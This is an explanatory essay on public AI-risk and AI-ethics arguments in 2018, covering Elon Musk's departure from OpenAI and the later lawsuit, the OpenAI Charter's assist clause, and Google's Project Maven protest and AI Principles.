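# AI risk and AI ethics on Twitter in 2018: Musk's exit from OpenAI, the OpenAI Charter, Project Maven and Google Duplex

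## Who was arguing about AI on Twitter when Elon Musk left OpenAI's board?

In the first half of 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released, four events set off public quarrels about artificial intelligence (AI), many of them on Twitter (now X). In February Elon Musk left the board of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. In April OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. Google employees spent the spring protesting against their company's work for the Pentagon, and in May Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phoned businesses in a voice that passed for human.

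People who worked on the harms and risks of AI fell roughly into two camps. The AI ethics camp consisted of researchers, critics and activists concerned mainly with harms that existing systems were already causing: deception, bias, surveillance, military use and unaccountable corporate power. The AI safety camp consisted of researchers and writers concerned mainly with keeping future, much more capable AI under control and avoiding catastrophe. Many of them had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or outperform people at most kinds of work.

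### The two camps and their venues

On the ethics side, the most discussed research that February was *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker had founded the AI Now Institute at New York University the year before, and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote about technology for a wide newspaper audience. These people used Twitter heavily, but they also had books, opinion pages, institute reports and an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which first met that month.

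The safety side's founding texts were by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, gave it a technical agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was its most senior academic advocate. Much of its conversation took place away from Twitter, on the forum LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, personal blogs, podcasts and newsletters. For example, the March 2018 newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, linked to new research write-ups, a podcast transcript, two essays by the researcher Paul Christiano, and Christiano's offer of $120,000 in total to independent researchers with promising alignment projects.

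Safety and ethics researchers differed over more than time horizon. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers see a problem of control and trace failures to badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers see a problem of justice and trace failures to the institutions and historical inequities behind a system. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers say that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build anything from.

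Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the gap. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. By keyword, 2,874 of the papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and only 609 mixed the two. The researchers then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1% were between people in the same camp. If people in two groups of about these sizes chose co-authors at random, the figure would be near 50%.

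The headline number needs some care, though. Just over half of those 4,564 authors had published on both sides and counted as "mixed", but the published percentages only make sense if there were two groups. Either the calculation left out the mixed authors or the method assigned them to one camp or the other. The other measures also show a separation, but a less dramatic one. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The best-connected 1% of authors sat on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, compared with 52.9% in the shuffled network. The separation in this literature is real, but a good part of the reported fragility looks like an ordinary feature of co-authorship networks.

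The study is also poor evidence of who was arguing on Twitter in 2018, because it begins in 2020 and counts papers, excluding journal articles and preprints. People who never write papers together may still argue on Twitter every day.

### What survives of the tweets

It would be hard to run the equivalent study on tweets from early 2018. The Library of Congress had been archiving every public tweet, but from 1 January 2018 it kept only a selection. In 2023 Twitter ended the free access that academics had used to collect tweets in bulk. Users have also deleted posts and whole accounts. Many of the tweets from that spring that people still cite survive because journalists copied them into articles.

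Tweets quoted in news stories are a skewed sample, because reporters favor the famous, the angry, the concise and people they already follow. A quoted tweet is good evidence that a named person wrote certain words on a certain day, but it is poor evidence of how many people agreed and no evidence of what Twitter users as a whole thought. The absence of quoted tweets from a camp is even harder to interpret, since it may only mean that no reporter looked there.

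### Musk's tweets that spring

Musk's posts are well preserved. He was not a researcher, but he was by far the most famous person voicing the safety camp's central fear, and he had called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization".

Musk's sharpest exchange of the period was with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who belonged to neither camp. Pinker had just published *Enlightenment Now*, a defence of progress in which he argues that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. On a Wired podcast, he said that if Musk took the threat seriously, he would "stop building those self-driving cars", and noted that Musk was not worried about the cars choosing to mow people down on pavements. Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that if even Pinker could not tell narrow AI, such as a car's, from general AI, "humanity is in deep trouble" (Morris, 2018, *Elon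 Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*). General AI, he wrote, "*literally* has a million times more compute power" and an "open-ended utility function", meaning a goal with no natural stopping point.

Morris sided with Musk and called Pinker's remark "deeply silly". He was right on the narrow point that someone can build a system to keep a car in its lane, which has no goals concerning humanity, while fearing a very different machine. Musk's "literally" was odd, though, since nobody had built the general system whose computing power he was comparing. Musk's tweet also did not address the argument in Pinker's book, which was about general AI and why anyone should expect it to seek power, and it only partly answered the charge of hypocrisy. A week earlier OpenAI had attributed Musk's departure to Tesla's growing focus on AI, and the later testimony about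 what he told OpenAI's staff that month concerns plans well beyond driver assistance.

On 6 April Musk tweeted about AI again, saying that nothing would affect humanity's future more than digital superintelligence. The tweet promoted *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary by Chris Paine in which Musk appears, and Musk paid for it to stream free that weekend. In early 2018, a general audience on Twitter saw AI safety as a celebrity, a film and a prediction of doom, and saw little of the technical work on LessWrong or in MIRI's newsletter.

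### The exit as OpenAI announced it

OpenAI (2018) announced Musk's departure on 20 February in a post about donors. After welcoming several new ones, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, OpenAI said that Musk would leave the board but "continue to donate and advise the organization". It explained that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his leaving would remove "a potential future conflict". The remaining board members were Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Holden Karnofsky and Sam Altman. OpenAI also promised to set out its principles in the coming months, which it did in the Charter.

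Reporters mostly accepted the explanation. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, reported it alongside Musk's earlier warnings about AI and his public row with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. A writer for Vice, in *Elon Musk Steps Down From Open Source AI Group*, asked why the conflict had arisen now and not two years earlier, since Tesla had been working on self-driving cars all along. Neither article quotes a tweet reacting to the news.

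The safety camp's newsletters also gave Musk's departure little attention. MIRI's gave it one neutral line among the March links, directly above an item on a new OpenAI paper. Perhaps the news did not look like a defeat, since Tallinn was a leading funder of safety research and Karnofsky, who stayed on the board, ran a foundation that funded much of the field. People may also have said plenty on Twitter that nobody saved. The departure had little to do with the harms the ethics camp studied.

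### Why Musk left: the later accounts

Musk gave a fuller explanation on Twitter in February 2019. He wrote that he had needed to concentrate on engineering and manufacturing problems at Tesla and SpaceX, and that Tesla was competing with OpenAI for some of the same people. He also gave a new reason, that he had disagreed with some of what the OpenAI team wanted to do. A month later OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors.

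In March 2023 Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor reported a struggle for control. By this account, Musk told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google and proposed to run the laboratory himself. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board and backed out of a large planned donation.

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, and in March OpenAI published a set of emails with its own account of events. By this account, Musk and the other founders agreed in late 2017 that they needed a for-profit company, and Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the chief executive job. He withheld funding during the talks, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries. In the 2018 post, OpenAI had thanked Hoffman for "significantly increasing" his contribution without saying why. When the talks failed, Musk suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla. In early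 February 2018 he forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and commented that this was "exactly right". OpenAI added in a later timeline that Musk had warned in January 2018 of "certain failure" without such a merger.

These emails are the best evidence on the question because people wrote them at the time, without a trial in mind, but one side of a lawsuit chose which ones to publish. Musk's testimony in 2026 did not contradict their main points. He said that he had at first sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, but that new shareholders would have diluted his share over time, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. The Star's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that he said he left to focus on SpaceX and Tesla, which is close to what he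 tweeted in 2019. Altman testified that the co-founders thought no single person should control AGI, and that Musk's departure lifted the morale of employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

### The staff meeting of February 2018

The most telling evidence about Musk's exit is testimony about a meeting that the public knew little about in 2018, where he said goodbye to 50 or 60 employees. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI full time two months earlier and is now its "chief futurist", described the meeting in court on 13 May 2026, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. He testified that Musk gave the Tesla conflict as a reason for leaving, explaining that he expected to recruit engineers who might otherwise work for OpenAI. Achiam said Musk was also unhappy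 with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and wanted to pursue AGI separately so he could build it faster.

Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race. Achiam told him that racing to AGI was unsafe when people understood so little about it. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial live for The Verge, quote Achiam describing Musk's plan as "obviously unsafe and reckless". Achiam said Musk then snapped and called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a small trophy with a golden jackass and the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

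Musk denied in his own testimony that the incident took place. Achiam had reasons to favour OpenAI, since he agreed under cross-examination that his equity in the company had been worth more than $10 million. The trophy supports Achiam's account of the insult but is weaker evidence of exactly what Musk proposed, although Brockman also testified that Musk told staff he would pursue AI inside Tesla, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*.

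If Achiam's account is broadly right, dozens of employees knew that the 2018 post was incomplete. The Tesla conflict was real, but the post left out the quarrel over control and speed. The account would also mean that someone in the safety camp made one of the first safety objections to Musk's own plans, face to face in a closed meeting, in the same month as the Pinker tweet.

### What the verdict decided

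On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, found for OpenAI after two hours of deliberation. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors found Musk had sued after the three-year limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

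The judge had earlier refused to end the case over the time limit for filing, because Musk offered a timeline that put his claims within it, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The jury rejected that timeline and answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reproduces. Both sides then claimed more than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote that Altman and Brockman had beyond question stolen a charity.

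So the court did not need to decide why Musk left in 2018, and it never did. It also did not weigh his fears about AI against his conduct. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that the judge had told the parties, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought such appeals were very rarely possible, because a time limit is usually a clear rule. Even a successful appeal would depend first on when Musk knew enough to sue, which is a question about the years after he left.

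## What did the OpenAI Charter promise, and who took notice?

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018, seven weeks after it announced Musk's departure. The Charter is about a page long. It first states OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, then makes commitments under four headings.

OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition is based on economic output, a system could meet it without being conscious or thinking like a person. The requirement of autonomy would exclude even a brilliant system if it needed a human operator at every step. OpenAI did not explain whether "most" work means most jobs or most of the money paid for them, whether manual work counts, or who would measure this.

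OpenAI added that it would try to build AGI itself, but would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build it. That commitment underlies the Charter's best-known promise, to step aside for another project, which a company could hardly make if its mission were to build AGI first.

### The four heads

Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's good, and not to help anyone use AI in ways that hurt humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for a trustee's duty to put someone else's interests first. It also warned that it would need a lot of money, and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders. This principle comes closest to the concerns of the ethics camp, but the Charter does not mention bias, surveillance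 or privacy. Unlike Google's AI Principles, published two months later, it also lists no uses of AI that the company would refuse to work on.

The Charter's second section, "long-term safety", commits OpenAI to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to get other AI developers to adopt it. It also contains the assist clause, a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.

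Under "technical leadership", OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI seems to have reasoned that nobody would listen to a laboratory with weak systems. That position is in tension with the assist clause, because a laboratory that insists on staying ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

The Charter's last section, "cooperative orientation", covers work with other research and policy institutions. In it, OpenAI said that it published most of its research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This happened within a year, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse.

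### How the assist clause works

OpenAI introduced the clause by saying it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. When two laboratories are close to building AGI, each has a reason to cut its testing short, because the other may get there first. If the one behind has promised to drop out and help, the leader can slow down without losing its lead to the other. This works only if the leader believes the promise, and a third laboratory that has made no such promise could still overtake it.

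The other project must be "value-aligned", which presumably means that it shares OpenAI's aim of benefiting everyone, and "safety-conscious". It must also come close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter contains no test for these conditions and no outside judge, so in practice OpenAI decides whether a competitor deserves its help.

OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" at building AGI. It did not say whose forecast would count, and forecasts of AGI differ by decades. Because the threshold is only an example of what a trigger "might" be, reaching it would not automatically bind OpenAI. OpenAI left everything else, including what "assisting" involves, to case-by-case agreements.

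### A worked case

Suppose OpenAI has one serious rival, Laboratory B. OpenAI's forecasters give B a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI 20%. They have studied B's safety research and think well of it. The Charter's promise then applies about as clearly as it ever could, and OpenAI should stop competing with B and start helping it.

The Charter still doesn't settle what happens if talks fail because B wants OpenAI's computers and best researchers but refuses to give OpenAI a say in how B shares out the benefits. It is also unclear whether "stop competing" means only cancelling the training of new frontier models or also withdrawing the products that pay for it.

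If B's chance is instead 45%, it falls short of the suggested trigger and OpenAI may carry on. If B's chance is 60% but OpenAI puts its own at 70%, B has passed the trigger, yet OpenAI can reply that B will not come close "before we do". (Both figures can be above half because both laboratories might succeed within the same two years.) The promise therefore gives the least protection in a close race, the situation OpenAI said it was worried about.

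Finally, suppose B is at 60% but careless about safety. OpenAI then owes it nothing, which is sensible because helping a reckless laboratory could make things worse. But OpenAI would have a strong reason to race the rival most likely to neglect safety.

### Who took notice in April 2018

The warmest reactions came from the safety camp, outside Twitter. One writer, in a weekly newsletter on alignment research, was very excited by the Charter and singled out the assist clause as a sign that important developers could cooperate and avoid a race. On the camp's main discussion forum, someone who posted a link to the Charter found it encouraging but did not know OpenAI well enough to judge whether it would keep to its principles. In June a user thought the Charter was very good news and wondered why nobody on the forum was mentioning it.

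The replies to the forum link went back to a dispute from OpenAI's launch in December 2015. Musk and Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted AI to be widespread, so that no single company or person could control a vastly superior machine. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was widely read in the safety camp, attacked the idea in *Should AI Be Open?* He imagined a race between "Dr. Good", who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and "Dr. Amoral", who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. Dr. Good's best hope is to gain a lead by attracting the most talented researchers, but he would lose it by publishing his designs.

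Alexander accepted that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, sharing it would stop anyone from using a monopoly to gain too much power. But he thought this benefit was too small to justify the risk of sharing AI that might improve suddenly and escape control. OpenAI conceded a fair amount of this in the Charter. It now expected to publish less for safety reasons, and it promised to give way to a Dr. Good who was ahead. Some forum users replied that OpenAI's staff had always treated openness as conditional, so the change may have been smaller than it looked.

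The technology press read the Charter differently. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), published the day after the Charter, said that OpenAI "wants to make machines smarter than people". This turned the definition of AGI into the mission, although OpenAI's stated mission was about who benefits. The article also reported that OpenAI would discontinue its research if another company seemed to be on the verge of AGI, but left out the conditions about values and safety and the promise to help. It usefully quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that OpenAI had worked with other institutions to make sure the principles "felt right not just to us".

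Nine days after OpenAI published the Charter, its strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, testified to a House subcommittee. He spoke on 18 April about ethical norms, the workforce, and the need to measure AI's progress. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) includes the full Charter and mentions artificial general intelligence only there. Clark wrote much more about deepfakes, propaganda and jobs. He noted that job forecasts differed widely. For 2020, for example, the World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy about 7 million jobs and create 2 million, while the research firm Gartner expected it to create more than it destroyed.

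Clark also gave the ethics camp credit. He said that when researchers exposed bias in AI systems, the operators usually made substantive changes, and he praised AI Now for working with communities that automated decisions were likely to affect. He took this as evidence that shared norms can work before any law exists, and presented the Charter as another such norm, a public commitment that other companies could copy. So OpenAI, the laboratory with the most explicit plan for AGI, was talking to legislators largely in terms of present harms. The audience of politicians may partly explain this, but it still suggests that the two camps had something in common.

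Searches now find very few tweets about the Charter from either camp, and no discussion of it by the leading ethics critics. Many posts from that spring are gone, so this does not show that the critics ignored it. One of Clark's tweets survives in a footnote to his testimony, which cites a video he posted on 1 March in which software mapped one president's face onto another's.

### What became of the promise

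The assist clause faced its first serious test inside OpenAI in 2019, when the company was negotiating a large investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, according to New Yorker reporting quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him.

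Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he has a stake in this story. His figure also seems high, because OpenAI had promised to assist another project, which it could do without merging, by lending it staff or computing power. But a merger would be the fullest form of assistance, and an investor with a veto over it would have had good reason to object.

In October 2025 the Charter gained some legal backing. OpenAI was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and needed California not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new corporation to publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission. The protection is thin. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must give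 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, but rewriting the Charter's assist clause is not one of them. The "Delaware charter" on that list is the corporation's certificate of incorporation, a different document. The agreement also refers to the Charter "as published" on OpenAI's website, and it is unclear whether that means the October 2025 text or whatever version is posted at the time.

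Then, on 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles*, in which Altman (2026) listed five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist clause is missing. The closest thing to it is a prediction that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the old promise in one way, because it could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead. But Altman did not say what would trigger this collaboration, and he did not promise to stop competing with anyone. He also described the GPT-2 decision as a "misplaced worry", though one that had taught OpenAI to release its systems in stages.

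Desmarais (2026) went further than the evidence in concluding for Euronews, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not mention or withdraw the Charter, although he promised in the same text to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's Charter page still carried the assist clause and introduced the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". But OpenAI (2026) wrote in its June policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work. OpenAI's own pages therefore show no formal replacement of the old text, but the company seems to use the new one when it explains itself.

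The watchdog campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reached a similar view in September. It rated OpenAI compliant with its duty to publish the Charter, but noted that the company had given little public indication of how it regards the assist clause. The campaign asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on its mission whether it still stands by the promise and how it has prepared to keep it.

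### Has the trigger already been met?

By 2026 there was a serious argument that the Charter's condition for helping a rival had been met. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman predicted that by the end of the year OpenAI would have something running internally that he would count as AGI. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company, and Desmarais reported that its valuation in April was level with OpenAI's. Valuation is only a rough guide to technical progress, but if OpenAI is months away from AGI and Anthropic is anywhere near it, then Anthropic surely has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. On this view, OpenAI should already be helping Anthropic.

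Altman's forecast was about OpenAI. If he is right, OpenAI will build AGI first or at about the same time as any rival, so no rival will have come close "before we do". OpenAI could also say that it has never judged Anthropic to be value-aligned, and that the two-year figure was only an example.

The Charter's wording supports this answer. A rival has plausibly passed the suggested number, but that alone was never enough to activate the promise. However, almost any laboratory confident of its own progress could give the same answer until it lost. OpenAI's recent statements make a voluntary withdrawal look even less likely. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI proposed shared safety standards for AI developers. They also wrote that, from a commercial perspective, competition "drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration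 of power.

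## What did the Project Maven protest win from Google?

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in April 2017, that uses AI to sort through drone video, because the military's drones collect far more of it than analysts can watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, revealed Google's part in it on the news site Gizmodo on 6 March 2018. By early June, thousands of employees had protested, and Google had decided to let the contract lapse and had published its AI Principles, which included a list of uses it would refuse. Both concessions fell short of what the employees had asked for, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

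### What Google was doing for the Pentagon

Google told Gizmodo that it was supplying tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, to help the military recognize objects in unclassified footage. According to a spokesperson, the software picked out images for a person to check, and its uses were "non-offensive". The Pentagon wanted software that could detect as many as 38 categories of object. Conger and Cameron wrote that Maven could also track individuals as they entered and left different places, and that the military had reportedly used it against the Islamic State since December.

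The term "open source" understated Google's role. Anyone could download TensorFlow for free, so the Pentagon was paying for expertise. An internal timeline shows Google engineers working continually with the military to improve the product, including its user interface, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). In October 2017, a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the product. The week before, the general who helped lead Maven had met 50 people working on the project at Google.

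Google also played down the contract's value. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told employees it was worth "only" $9 million. In emails from September 2017, a member of the defence sales team had put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year, and linked the deal to a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. Google worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that stopped either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent.

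Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned in the same emails that the story would be "red meat to the media". She reminded her colleagues of Elon Musk's tweet that month about AI causing a third world war. The emails show that Google executives were already thinking about Musk's tweets, which many researchers found exaggerated, before most employees had heard of Maven. The quoted passages are about publicity and don't show what Li thought of the work itself.

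### The protest, March to June 2018

The dispute began inside Google when Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website. Many engineers came to fear that the technology would help single out people to kill. Meredith Whittaker of AI Now, a leading figure in the ethics camp, called the discovery "a watershed moment". She also led a research group at Google, so she was objecting to her own employer's work.

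*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018), in the New York Times, reported that by 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The number of signatures later passed 4,000. In May, a few days after Google had shown off Duplex, Fortune (2018) reported that employees were resigning over Maven. About a dozen resigned.

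Outside academics joined the protest that month through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. Lilly Irani of the University of California, San Diego, invited colleagues to sign an open letter, as one of them recalled in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018). By 25 June it had 1,179 signatures. The signatories of ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* include Kate Crawford of AI Now, as well as the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the AI professors Toby Walsh and Bart Selman. The letter was addressed to Google's co-founder Larry Page, and his former doctoral supervisor, Terry Winograd, signed it, as did a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

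On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) recounts that she said the backlash had been bad for the company, and that Google had pursued the deal when it was actively seeking military work. Neither statement was an admission that the work was wrong. Pichai published the AI Principles six days after Greene's announcement.

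### The argument over drone footage

Greene had assured staff that the software would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The employees began their letter, which the Guardian republished as *We work for Google* (2018), by objecting that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses. They argued that the military could easily use the technology for those tasks once Google delivered it.

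They then argued that Google would share the blame: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." Taken literally, this would make Google answerable for every army that uses its maps. The letter is more convincing if responsibility depends on how closely a company is involved, and the employees did stress that Maven was a customized system for drone surveillance. After the Principles came out, Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist quoted by Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), raised the same difficulty, asking what a developer still owes the world after releasing a technology with both civilian and military uses.

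Finally, the employees argued that military work would damage users' trust in Google, which holds personal data on billions of people, and make it harder for the company to hire. They said similar work by Microsoft and Amazon was no excuse, because Google's history, reach and "don't be evil" motto set it apart. They asked Pichai to cancel Maven immediately and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

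Google's main reply was that a person would review whatever the software flagged. It also said that the technology would save lives and spare people tedious work, according to TechRepublic's *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department*. That is a serious point, because an analyst who can tell a bus from a military truck may prevent a massacre, and a tired analyst with too many hours of video is more likely to confuse the two.

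The academics answered both claims. They predicted that commanders who came to see the software as reliable would be tempted to reduce or drop human review, and they cited Pentagon plans to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. As for saving lives, they argued that more accurate image analysis would not fix the deeper problems with targeted killing. The United States had carried out strikes on people whose identities it did not know, based on patterns of behaviour seen from the air, and critics said that analysts had counted adult men as militants by default. Software that detected adult men more reliably would not correct that assumption.

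The academics were extrapolating, since reports at the time described human analysts making the decisions. Still, Google's assurance covered only how the Pentagon was using the software in 2018. The company offered no way to hold the Pentagon to that use later.

### What Twitter added

Most of the protest took place off Twitter. Employees argued on mailing lists, in a staff meeting and through a petition, then leaked documents to reporters, usually anonymously. Greene and Pichai replied in meetings and blog posts. Google's later behaviour suggests the internal channels mattered most. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said in 2026 that the company had learned from the episode to crack down on internal communication, and had closed many mailing lists and its internal social network.

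Most of the tweets that reporters preserved are from outsiders judging the Principles in June. Rappler, a news site, quoted the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, congratulating "the Googlers and others who have worked hard" to get Maven cancelled. It also quoted Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who tweeted that the Principles owed more to Jeremy Bentham than to Kant, but were "a good start". Calo was joking that Google proposed to weigh benefits against harms, as Bentham would, instead of setting absolute duties, as Kant would. He also called Google's statement that it would not facilitate violence or totalitarian surveillance "meaningful".

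Miles Brundage, who researched AI policy at Oxford and was closer to the safety camp, tweeted, "Bit vague in places. But it's a start." Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* reports that he pointed out that a ban on technology for causing "injury to people" might still allow cyberattacks, or autonomous weapons aimed at buildings. A digital rights group, a law professor and a safety-minded policy researcher therefore had much the same reaction. Their quoted tweets show no sign of a quarrel between the two camps, though three tweets are thin evidence.

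### Would the AI Principles have ruled out Maven?

In the AI Principles, Google set out seven objectives. Its AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available only for uses that fit the other six. Google then listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy. Two of them bear most directly on Maven:

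- weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injuring them;
- technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

Software that flags objects for a human analyst probably passes the weapons test, because its principal purpose is to sort video and at least one human decision separates a flagged truck from a missile. The same software would clearly fail if it ran on an armed drone and sent coordinates straight to a weapon. Many cases fall in between, such as a program that ranks trucks by how likely they are to be targets, and the word "directly" doesn't make clear whether they pass.

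The surveillance test depends on norms that governments dispute. Peter Asaro, who helped organize the academics' letter, said even the norms on drone surveillance were contested. He thought Maven raised issues that, depending on how one interprets them, should have led Google to reject it, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*.

The other two exclusions are no stricter. One rules out technology likely to cause overall harm, but allows a risky project if Google believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The other covers technology whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted" principles of international law and human rights, so it does not rule out labelling objects in a video.

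Google said that it would not have bid for Maven if the Principles had existed, and a representative told a reporter that the project was too close for comfort. The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, however, judged that the wording would hypothetically have permitted it. Google would therefore have turned Maven down as a matter of judgement, and the company could later decide differently.

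### Critics and defenders

EFF was more critical in its own analysis than on Twitter. It mainly objected that Google had not committed to independent review, which left the public relying on secret internal processes. It also thought Google was avoiding hard questions by deferring to "widely accepted" law, when nobody had settled how that law applied to AI. It noted that many countries spy on the citizens of almost every other country, so a company could call nearly any surveillance normal. In *Google*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 welcomed the Principles but found that they fell short of international human rights standards.

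Bloomberg reported that employees were lukewarm about the Principles. One who had signed the petition thought the limit on surveillance was good but too cautiously worded. The Principles also fell well short of a ban on "warfare technology", because Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google still hoped to win parts of the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract.

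The Principles can be defended as unusually specific for their time. Microsoft's chief executive had proposed similar principles in 2016 without mentioning the military. Google named things it would not build, planned an internal board to enforce the rules, and gave employees a published standard to hold it to. EFF criticized the Principles but recommended that other technology companies consider adopting similar guidelines. Any rule loose enough to allow search and rescue will also leave room for argument. But the critics were right about enforcement, because a company that makes, interprets and polices its own promise can drop it whenever it wants.

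### The safety camp and the weapons pledge

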